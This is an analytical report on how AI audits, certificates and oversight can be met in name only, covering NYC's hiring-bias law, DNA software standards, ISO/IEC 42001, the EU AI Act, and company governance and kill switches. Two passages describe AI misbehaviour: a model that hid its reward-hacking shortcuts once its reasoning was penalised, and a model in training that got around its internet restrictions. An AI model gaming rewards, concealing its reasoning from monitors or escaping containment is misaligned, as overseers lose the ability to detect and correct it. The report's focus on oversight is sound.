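A buyer can ask an AI vendor for several kinds of audit or certificate, but these check very different things. In the table, "proven" means that someone has shown that a published audit or certificate met the formal rule without serving the rule's purpose. "Opportunity" means that the rules would allow this, but nobody has shown it happening.

| Scheme | What it checks | Who checks | Nominal compliance |
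|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Whether a hiring tool favours some sexes or races | An auditor hired by the employer or vendor | Proven for a few audits, extent unknown |
| ASB 018, an American standard for DNA software | How well the software performs in a crime laboratory | The laboratory | Opportunity, with one case close to proof |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI work | A certification body hired by the organisation | Opportunity |
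| EU AI Act | Whether a high-risk system meets legal requirements | Usually the company that sells it | Opportunity, since the main duties do not apply yet |

### The bias audit in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or screens candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days' notice before using the tool.

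The audit is mostly arithmetic. For a tool that picks candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, called the selection rate, and divides it by the rate for the group with the highest rate to get the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial groups and for combinations of race and sex.

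Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, under the four-fifths rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The enforcing agency's official guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023), confirms that the law does not require employers to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 therefore complies with Local Law 144 by publishing that number. Unlike Local Law 144, Illinois's human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

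For tools that give scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, which can hide bias among the top candidates. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The published audit would show a perfect impact ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 16 of them are men, then 16% of the men and 4% of the women get interviews, a ratio of 0.25.

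Under the rules, an auditor is not independent if she works for the employer or the tool's vendor, has a financial interest in either, or helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. But the city doesn't approve auditors, and the vendor may commission the audit of its own product. An auditor can therefore qualify as independent even if she depends on the vendor for future contracts.

### Employers decide whether the law applies to them

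New York City's AI hiring law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets this test only when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, such as a manager's opinion.

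Two employers can therefore rent the same tool and have different duties. An employer that weights the tool's score at 40% and interviews and CVs at 30% each needs an audit, while one that weights all three equally can argue that it doesn't need one.

The tool may still determine most of the second employer's decisions. Suppose the interviewers and CV reviewers give almost everyone 7 or 8 out of 10, while the tool's scores range from 1 to 10. If all three scores have equal weight, the tool can change a candidate's total by 3 points, while the interview and CV together can change it by only about 0.7. The tool will usually determine who ranks first, even though it is formally one of three criteria.

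An employer can decide that it is outside the law without declaring this or having anyone confirm it, which is weaker than self-declaration. The law also doesn't cover tools that search a database of CVs or choose whom to invite to apply, so software can exclude people before they become candidates without ever being audited.

### Why a missing notice does not prove a breach

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers obeyed the law. In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct any errors. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

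It would be easy to conclude that 95% of employers were breaking the law. But Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing:

- The employer doesn't use such a tool.
- It uses one but has never heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool is not covered.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit but has chosen not to publish it.
- It sends its notices by email or post.
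- It has published the documents where applicants are unlikely to find them.

An employer may have lawful or unlawful reasons for not publishing an audit, and the public can't tell which apply. The study calls this "null compliance". The public also doesn't know how many of the 267 employers used a tool that the law covers. If only 16 did, 14 published audits would be an excellent result, but if 160 did, fewer than one in ten complied.

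The employers' answers are inconclusive. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One reported that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs, a real change in conduct that leaves no audit to find. The sample also came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

Some employers appear to hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

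An employer has a financial reason to withhold such a report. The fine is up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a single violation that lasts a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant win a much larger sum in a discrimination case. An employer that withholds its audit and keeps using the tool is breaking the law rather than complying nominally. The discretion over coverage helps the employer escape notice, because outsiders can't tell it from an employer with no tool.

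### Published audits that reveal little

Gerchick and colleagues spent over a year collecting every audit they could find and analysed 116 of them, contained in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study's nine low ratios out of 386, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and needs only one low ratio to be included in the 53%. The later study also covers another year of audits.

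The clearest cases of nominal compliance are audits that used invented data. An auditor may use "test data" when there are too few real applicants to calculate meaningful results, and the city sets no requirements for how to produce it. About 16% of the reports relied on test data. In at least one, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 however the tool treats real applicants. Other test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. If the employers were entitled to use test data, these audits satisfied the rule but provided no evidence about bias. The researchers don't say how many of the test-data audits were this poor.

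Real data can also be uninformative. An auditor may pool data on applicants from several employers, and an employer using a tool for the first time may rely on an audit that includes none of its own applicants. The researchers noticed identical results in reports posted by different companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer, which probably came from the same underlying analysis. The rules allow this, but an applicant to either company can't tell from these reports how the tool treats people who apply there.

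Missing information about applicants creates more uncertainty, and 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. To see how much this matters, let s be the number of women known to have been selected, n the number known to have applied and x the number of applicants whose sex is unknown. If all the unknown applicants were women, the women's selection rate would lie between

**s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)**

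In the earlier example, s is 40 and n is 100. If another 50 applicants didn't state their sex, the women's rate could be from 40/150 to 90/150, or 27% to 60%. Dividing those rates by the men's rate of 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.2, whereas the published table shows 0.8.

On this assumption, 70% of the reported ratios could actually be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they resemble the other applicants, the figure falls to 28%. Many of the published ratios are therefore too uncertain to rule out discrimination, although this does not show that the tools discriminate.

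Some auditors and vendors claimed much more than this. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias. Making such claims on the basis of a limited calculation is audit-washing, even if the calculation is correct.

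### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how New York City had enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* says these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt, who wrote it, write for DCI, a consulting firm that sells bias audits and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

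The 17 are potential violations, and several may concern the same company. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the review did not cover companies that published none. Still, the gap is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. According to DLA Piper, the agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The Comptroller's staff did better mainly by reading the documents more carefully, and they did not retest any tools.

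The agency relied on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place. The operator told one caller to complain to the employer. To complain, an applicant would also need to know that a tool had rejected her, which is hard to find out if the employer has sent no notice.

Six months earlier, the agency's then commissioner had told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) that the agency was no expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law and had seen few complaints. She promised an "education-first approach". After the Comptroller's report, the agency said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and agreed to ask for demonstrations of tools.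 But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified.

Wright and colleagues had written that the law does not let the agency investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the agency can do so but rarely does. If the Comptroller is right, the city could improve enforcement without changing the law.

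The agency has become more aggressive in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. In May he testified that it could employ 561 people, the most in its history, though only 409 were in post (*Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, 2026). He listed cases against delivery apps, restaurants, employment agencies and a car dealer, but none under Local Law 144. In October he set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) names algorithmic decisions among his priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. These are reasons to expect more enforcement, but not yet evidence that employers face a higher risk of detection under this law.

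### Five DNA software audits and the wording that let them pass

Local Law 144 leaves employers to judge whether it covers them. Crime laboratories similarly judge how much testing is enough when they check DNA analysis software under ASB 018, a standard published in 2020 by the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences.

The software is for difficult samples, such as a swab that contains DNA from several people. An analyst enters the sample, a suspect's DNA profile and her own estimate of how many people contributed. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the evidence fits two explanations, one in which the suspect's DNA is in the mixture and one in which it isn't. A high ratio can help to convict someone. Before a laboratory uses the software on real cases, it has to test how well the software works in its own setting. The tests should also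 establish which kinds of sample give reliable results.

These limits have affected whether courts admit evidence. Judges in two federal cases, *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, excluded results because the samples were outside what the laboratory had tested. In another, *Anderson*, the court treated compliance with published standards, including those of the academy's board, as a reason to admit the evidence.

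In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) compared five reports of such tests with every requirement in ASB 018. Two reports came from New York City and one each from Colorado, Palm Beach and Maryland. When a requirement was ambiguous, they chose the most permissive reading. All five reports could count as compliant, yet all fell short of the standard's aims. None specified, based on the errors found, which kinds of sample the laboratory should not analyse with the software.

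The wording explains much of the gap. The last column below suggests requirements that an auditor could check more easily.

| Wording in ASB 018 | What it allows | A checkable alternative |
|---|---|---|
| "Consider" the effect of misjudging the number of contributors | Noting whether the likelihood ratio goes up or down | Report error rates when the estimate is one too high and one too low |
| "Address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision | Testing precision on one four-person sample, as Maryland did | Report all four for each kind of sample the laboratory accepts |
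| Perform "sufficient" studies | Testing any number of samples without explaining the choice | State the required sample size, with reasons, before testing |
| Use samples that represent the intended casework | Saying that the software is fit for its purpose | List the intended kinds of sample before testing |
| Determine "limitations", a term the standard never defines | Describing errors without restricting use | List the kinds of sample that analysts may not use |

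The first row concerns a serious source of error, misjudging the number of contributors to a sample. In New York's 2021 tests, analysts underestimated this number in 25 of 40 five-person samples. Palm Beach and Maryland gave the software the true number when they measured its sensitivity and specificity. Their results therefore describe how the software performs when the analyst always gets the number right, which few analysts would do on complicated samples.

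The standard does not require a laboratory to define acceptable performance in advance, so almost any result can pass. Maryland found false negative rates of up to 16% and false positive rates of up to 1.3%, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected". That judgement may be defensible for difficult samples, but a defence lawyer might have chosen a different limit on error rates, and the report sets no limit that the software could have failed to meet.

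The standard also doesn't specify who must do the testing. A memo at the start of Colorado's report indicates that the software's developer submitted the summary and data, and the report carries the developer's copyright notice. If the developer ran the tests, it was in effect auditing its own product, and its staff may have made better estimates than the laboratory's analysts would.

This study is good evidence that the standard permits weak audits, but much weaker evidence that laboratories exploit it. Three of the five reports predate the standard, and only the Maryland report claims to comply with it. An accreditation body might also read the requirements more strictly than the researchers did. Two of the researchers frequently testify as experts in cases that involve this kind of software, so they know it unusually well and may be critical of it. The sample is also small and narrow,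 since roughly 100 American laboratories have probably written such reports and the five studied all used the same program.

But the early dates also support the researchers' main criticism. If laboratories could meet a new standard with tests they had finished years before, the standard probably required little improvement. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must act, the minimum they must do and the intermediate steps. They don't ask for the same error limit for every laboratory, so a standard could let each laboratory choose its own limit but require it to commit to one.

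### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, applies to an organisation's management system for AI. The organisation must set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, train staff, audit itself and correct problems. An annex lists controls for areas such as data quality and documentation. The organisation may omit some of these controls if it explains why in a statement of applicability.

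The certificate covers how a vendor manages risk, not how its model behaves. Suppose the hospital's software vendor discovers that its product ranks one elderly patient in ten too low. Under the standard, the vendor must assess this risk, decide what to do and have its managers approve whatever risk remains. The certifier can check that the vendor did all this, but the standard sets no maximum error rate. The vendor could keep its certificate without making the software accurate enough for the hospital, and another vendor with better software might have no certificate.

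The vendor also defines the scope. It can get certification for the office that develops its appointment-booking software and leave out the team that develops its software for emergency patients. It could then truthfully say "ISO 42001 certified" on its website, although the certificate would not cover the software the emergency department uses. A buyer should therefore read the certificate scope and ask for the statement of applicability to see whether the vendor has left out the controls the buyer cares about most.

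None of this proves that certified firms comply in name only. Research on ISO 14001, the environmental standard built on the same idea, gives some reason for concern, because certified facilities that implemented it poorly did no better than uncertified ones. But the AI standard is too new for a long-term comparison, and its certificates may be more informative. Having to record who is responsible for each model may also help firms find models that nobody is responsible for.

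ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The certifier must show that its auditors understand both AI and management systems, and must give them enough time for the organisation's size and the complexity of its AI work. Under the general standard, a certifier may not consult on a system it certifies and must wait at least two years before certifying a former consulting client.

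These rules should exclude auditors who know nothing about AI, and they address cheap, hurried audits. But the client still pays for the audit and chooses its certifier, as companies do in the security market where Delve operated, and the audit still assesses management rather than testing a model. Buyers should also check that a national accreditation body has approved the certifier for this standard, because ISO writes standards but doesn't issue certificates or supervise certifiers.

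### Self-assessment and outside assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates systems as well as management, and its requirements for high-risk systems include accuracy and human oversight. The company that develops the system or sells it under its own name (the provider) is responsible for the conformity assessment, and the assessment route depends on the system. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the dates.

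| System | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Most uses listed as high-risk, including hiring, education, credit scoring and emergency triage | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies the EU's official standards, and otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices | A notified body, under the law for that product | 2 August 2028 |

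The duties were originally due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so providers have a reason to sell early and avoid significant design changes.

On the self-assessment route, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, without needing an outside review first. The EU lets the vendor of a hiring tool assess itself, whereas New York requires an independent auditor. But the EU's requirements are much broader than a table of impact ratios. A false declaration is also risky, because authorities can demand the documentation and fine a large company that violates its duties as a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever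 is higher. As with the South African affidavit, the deterrent depends on how often someone checks.

A notified body has access to more evidence than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor. When it assesses a biometric system, it examines the technical documentation, can obtain the training and testing data, and can run its own tests if the provider's are inadequate. Under certain conditions it can also access the model. But the provider usually chooses the notified body and pays its fee.

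Providers can also avoid the strict rules by concluding that a system with a listed use is not high-risk because, for example, it only performs a narrow procedural task. They must document their reasons and show them to the authorities on request. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, which a tool that scores job applicants almost certainly does. An employer in the EU therefore couldn't avoid the rules for such a tool by lowering the weight of its score from 40% to a third.

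Emergency triage is on the list of uses that a provider may assess itself, so the hospital vendor can assess its own product unless the software also counts as a medical device that needs an outside check. In that case, a notified body must examine it. The hospital can check the product's label, where a notified body's four-digit number follows the CE mark if one took part in the assessment.

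## Finding out who controls an AI system

A hospital can easily find a CE mark, but the mark does not prove that the vendor's physician can stop a bad release. To learn whether she can, an examiner has to find out what happened when she disagreed with the engineers. The judges in the Swifambo case did something similar when they compared a company's official role with the decisions its contract left to it. An examiner of AI often has more evidence to work with, because software companies tend to log who changed what and when.

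### The decisions that amount to control

The examiner first fixes the product and version, since a certificate may cover a different one. She then compares documents with records for each of five decisions:

| Decision | Document | Record of use |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the model | Policy on who approves new training or settings | Log of changes and the account that made each one |
| Releasing it | Sign-off forms | Dates of sign-offs and releases, and the last release that someone blocked |
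| Stopping it | Incident plan | Time from alarm to halt in past incidents and drills |
| Overriding an output | Reviewers' job description | How often each reviewer overrides, and whether the outcome then changed |
| Appointing, funding or dismissing the overseers | Charter, contracts and budget | Who chose the last overseer, who left and why, and which budget requests failed |

The power to dismiss people can undo their control over other decisions. A physician who can veto releases has little control if the head of engineering can end her contract next month.

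The examiner should choose the cases herself. Suppose the vendor has made 24 releases in two years, and the physician signed a form for each. The examiner draws eight at random and finds that three signatures are dated after the software had reached hospitals. Unless messages or call records show that the physician had agreed to those three releases earlier, the physician didn't approve them, because she signed too late to block them.

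The examiner also needs to know who can release software without the physician's approval. Most companies let engineers skip approval in an emergency, which is reasonable, but if 10 of the 24 releases went out that way, she could veto only the other 14.

Next, the examiner traces what happened to an objection. She asks who raised it, who made the final decision, whether the software changed, and whether the objector still works there. One departure is weak evidence, since people leave jobs for many reasons, but former employees may speak more freely than current ones.

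The physician may have real power even if she has never refused a release, because engineers who expect a refusal will fix a problem before they ask her. The examiner can look for releases that changed or were delayed after the physician asked a question. The examiner can also run a drill in which the physician rejects a harmless test release without warning the engineers. The drill shows whether her rejection stops a release, but not whether she would dare to reject one when a large contract depends on it.

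### Reviewers who defer to the software

Many laws rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies from around the world in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". The last seven policies are meant to prevent this, but Green found that none defines "meaningful" precisely.

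Green also reviewed research on how people work with algorithms. Even experts often defer to an automated system and check less for themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges override risk-scoring tools more readily, but often to detain people despite a recommendation to release them. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

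The judges would pass any test of control because they make the decision, but their overrides may leave defendants worse off. A high override rate is therefore evidence that people control the decision, but not that they oversee the system well.

Some reviewers do better. Staff who screen reports of child neglect and abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a prediction tool's errors. Green mentions this result but concludes that the vast majority of research points the other way. Much of the field evidence comes from police and courts, and all of it predates today's language models. These models can write persuasive reasons for wrong answers, which might make reviewers trust them more, but the models may also make fewer errors.

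Green would require an agency to show that its form of oversight works, and then get public approval, before it uses an algorithm. One way to produce that evidence is to test reviewers with errors the examiner already knows about.

### Fifty inserted errors

Suppose a clinician reviews the software's urgency rankings for a group of hospitals. She handles 400 in an eight-hour shift without a break, which gives her 72 seconds for each (28,800 / 400), and she overrides about one in 100. If the software is wrong once in 100 cases, her override rate is the same whether she finds exactly those errors, which would make her work perfect, or overrides rankings at random, which would make it almost worthless.

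The examiner therefore inserts 50 rankings that a panel of doctors has agreed are wrong, five per shift over ten shifts. The rankings are for invented patients, so nobody receives the wrong treatment. The clinician knows that such tests happen but not when. She catches 4 of the 50, or 8%.

Luck matters with only 50 errors. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval,

**[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)**

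where p is the share she caught, n is the number of inserted errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.08 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 3% to 19%.

Even at the top of that range, she would miss four out of five errors of this type. If the vendor's certificate relies on human review to catch most errors, this result refutes that claim for this reviewer, workload and set of errors. If the software ranks 1% of real patients wrongly, and real errors are as hard to spot as the invented ones, she will miss 3.7 of the four wrong rankings in an average shift.

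The test doesn't show that she lacks authority. To find that out, the examiner has to check whether the ranking changed after she caught each of the four errors, and whether anyone changed it back. The test also doesn't prove that 72 seconds is too short. The hospitals could check this by halving her workload on randomly chosen days and comparing the results. Other reviewers may be better or worse, and if the panel chose unusually subtle errors, she would catch more than 8% in real work. It would also be premature to blame her. Green warns that oversight rules let vendors and agencies shift responsibility for an algorithm's failures onto the people who operate it.

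The examiner must also count false alarms, because a reviewer who overrode every ranking would catch all 50 errors. Over the ten shifts, the clinician also saw 3,950 ordinary rankings. If she overrode 316 of them, or 8%, she overrode them at the same rate as the inserted errors and was no better than chance at telling the two apart. If she overrode 40, or 1%, she was about eight times as likely to override an inserted error as an ordinary ranking. That would show some ability to recognise errors, and more time might help her.

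### Why reports are weak evidence

People who expect punishment for an honest answer have a reason to lie, so asking reviewers how carefully they check may be unreliable, even though it would be cheaper. Google saw a comparable effect while training an AI model. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of shortcuts, which earn a good grade without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

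Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. This was one training run, and it isn't direct evidence about people. But a hospital that disciplines clinicians for noting "accepted without checking" should also expect fewer such notes, and it couldn't conclude from the drop that clinicians check more. An examiner will learn more from records that nobody writes for her to read, such as how long each case stayed open on the reviewer's screen.

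### OpenAI's board before and after the restructuring

Boards and trustees are among the overseers of the companies that build the most capable models, and the most important question is often who can appoint or dismiss whom. In 2023 a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI, and on 17 November it used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, a major investor. Within five days the company had agreed to bring him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

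OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss Altman, but employees and an investor had enough power to reverse the decision. An examiner who had read only the bylaws would have missed this. However, the episode doesn't prove that the board couldn't have stopped a particular model. The directors gave the public little explanation for dismissing Altman, and the staff might have accepted a well-documented objection to a model.

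In October 2025 OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit can still appoint and remove the corporation's directors, and its board's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to halt a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that considers the restructuring a loss for the public, reviewed what is known about the commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

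The best evidence that the committee has real power comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in a lawsuit that it had twice formally requested delays to models. He said that its requests for information had caused delays at other times, and that the company had not pushed back. Many vetoes that exist on paper have no such record of use, and the informal delays suggest that the committee has influence even when it doesn't invoke its formal power. The testimony would be more useful if OpenAI disclosed when and why the committee had acted.

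The campaigners question the overseers' independence and resources. As of September 2026, every director except Kolter sat on both boards, so almost everyone who was supposed to check the corporation was also one of its directors. OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second director who would serve only the nonprofit, and had not yet done so. The committee consists of part-time board members, and the campaigners found no public evidence that it has its own staff. Directors who serve on both boards may hear about problems sooner, and the committee could borrow the company's experts, though those experts would depend on the company for their jobs.

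OpenAI also reports pausing its own work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how the company paused internal access to a model after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, then restored limited access with new safeguards. In August the company announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Such pauses are expensive, so they are good evidence that OpenAI's managers can stop its models. They are much weaker evidence that the committee can stop the managers, and the August announcement doesn't mention the committee.

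The record should also include decisions not to intervene. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a security test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". In July, agents from the company's tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The responders apparently had an opportunity to intervene but misjudged the danger, which is a different failure from lacking the power to act.

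### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, another leading AI company, lets outsiders choose some of its directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that these outsiders, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, had no financial stake in the company and would eventually choose a majority of its directors. Their appointees include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, whom they chose in 2025.

The trust is further removed from daily business than OpenAI's committee, because it chooses directors and doesn't approve individual models. The 2023 terms also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic argues that the trust is an experiment and somebody must be able to correct a mistake in its design. Shareholders could also use this clause to weaken the trust in a serious dispute.

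An examiner would need to know how large that majority must be and who holds the shares. She would also ask whether the trustees have ever appointed someone management opposed. If they haven't, the trustees and managers may have agreed on good candidates, or the trustees may have avoided a conflict.

### A halt within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) covers the period from a model's training to its public release. According to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before its public release. Outsiders also test the most capable models before release.

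During research, a central system at OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. It acts on the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't built a stop function into her own program. If the central system fails, output from the most advanced models also stops. The delay occurs because computers keep a temporary copy of the permission to run, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

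The 35 seconds begin with "a decision to intervene", according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem or decide what to do about it. An incident on 20 September, when a model in training got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot, shows how long those steps can take. The timings in the middle column come from TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

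| Step | September incident | OpenAI's stated standard |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Alert within 15 minutes | Alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system surfacing a concern |
| Responding | A person acknowledged the alert 3 minutes later | The system pages the safety, security and research teams |
| Deciding and halting | Another 2.5 hours, after an automatic shutdown failed | A pause if the teams can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, then a halt within 35 seconds |

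The model kept running for up to 168 minutes after it began to misbehave. OpenAI had announced a 30-minute rule for its highest-priority alerts a month earlier. If this alert had that priority, the run should have ended about two hours sooner.

Readers can't tell from the published timings how much of the delay came from the failed shutdown and how much from people hesitating. The central system may have solved the problem if the shutdown was to blame, but a faster halt will make little difference if people hesitated. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the failure itself, suspended work on its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking. It now also says that a job stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

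It matters which promises about reviews before release anyone can enforce. OpenAI has a voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, and a separate document for complying with Californian and EU law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models released to the public, but covers models used only internally in some cases. According to Not For Private Gain, the voluntary policy commits the company to working with outside testers, while the legal document provides only that it "may solicit and obtain input". OpenAI may well follow the stricter voluntary policy, but it can also rewrite it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that safety documentation should be required before a frontier training run continues, and treats a full evidence-based safety argument as an aspiration.

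### What an outsider could test

Most of these claims are testable, but only by someone whom the company lets in:

| Claim | Test | Limit of the test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI can halt output within 35 seconds | Choose running jobs at random, order a halt without notice and time it | A drill doesn't measure how long people hesitate in a real incident |
| A safety review precedes each new stage | Compare the dates of reviews with the first use in access logs | Correct dates don't prove that a review was thorough |
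| OpenAI's committee can halt a release | Read its contract with the company and trace the two delays | Two delays may not resemble a dispute over a major product |
| Anthropic's trustees choose directors | Read the charter and the records of each appointment | The trustees and management may never have disagreed |
| OpenAI's directors consider only its mission when they decide on safety | Read the minutes of decisions that cost the company money | Minutes record arguments, not motives |

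A drill in which someone has to stop a running job would give the clearest answer, because an outsider can choose the moment and measure the result. The auditor should also check whether anyone can restart the job without the approval of the person who stopped it.

The claim about directors' motives is the hardest to test. If the directors delayed a profitable model and the minutes contain a detailed discussion of its risks, that supports the claim. If they approved every model on schedule, the models may have been safe, or the directors may have put revenue first. Directors who know an examiner will read the minutes can also leave revenue out of them.

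## Designing an AI certification scheme, decision by decision

A certification scheme has to make access a condition of applying, because an outsider can measure how long a halt takes or trace an objection only if the company gives her access. The scheme's designer has nine other decisions to make, and a weak choice on any of them can allow a front to be certified.

| Decision | Weak default | Stronger option | Cost | Sign of failure |
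|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Manages AI responsibly" | A statement that a test could prove false | The certificate covers less | Nobody ever fails |
| Scope | The vendor draws it | The scheme includes whatever can change the certified decision | Longer audits that involve suppliers | Incidents happen just outside the scope |
| Evidence | Documents the vendor picks | Records, systems and staff the auditor picks | Higher fees and a risk of leaks | Audit reports repeat the vendor's wording |
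| Auditor | The vendor chooses and pays | The scheme draws one by lot and pays from a levy | Auditors know the vendor less well | Pass rates differ widely between auditors despite the draw |
| Backchecks | None, or a second look at the file | An unannounced second test | Up to half as much again as the audits | Backchecks miss fronts that the scheme planted |
| Scoring | All points add up | Control is a condition, and points cover the rest | One wrong judgement can sink an honest vendor | Many vendors barely pass on control |
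| Benefit | All of it at once | Part now, the rest after further checks | Honest vendors wait | Fronts have spent the money before anyone catches them |
| Sanctions | A fine for false statements | A general clause as well, with binding advance rulings | Legal uncertainty | The same structure returns under another name |
| Reopening | A fixed term | The certificate lapses after listed changes | Repeated reviews | Buyers use versions that nobody examined |
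| Publication | A badge | Scope, limits, redactions and failures | Embarrassment and some lost secrecy | Vendors advertise more than the certificate covers |

Each of these signs can have an innocent cause, so it should prompt an investigation, not a penalty.

### The claim

The hospital needs a claim specific enough for an examiner to prove any part of it false, because almost no vendor could fail a test of whether it "manages AI responsibly". For example, the claim could be that in version 3 of the software, as installed in the hospital's emergency department, clinicians can change any ranking before it affects a patient, nobody can release an update that the safety officer has rejected, and reviewers catch at least 80% of inserted errors at their normal workload.

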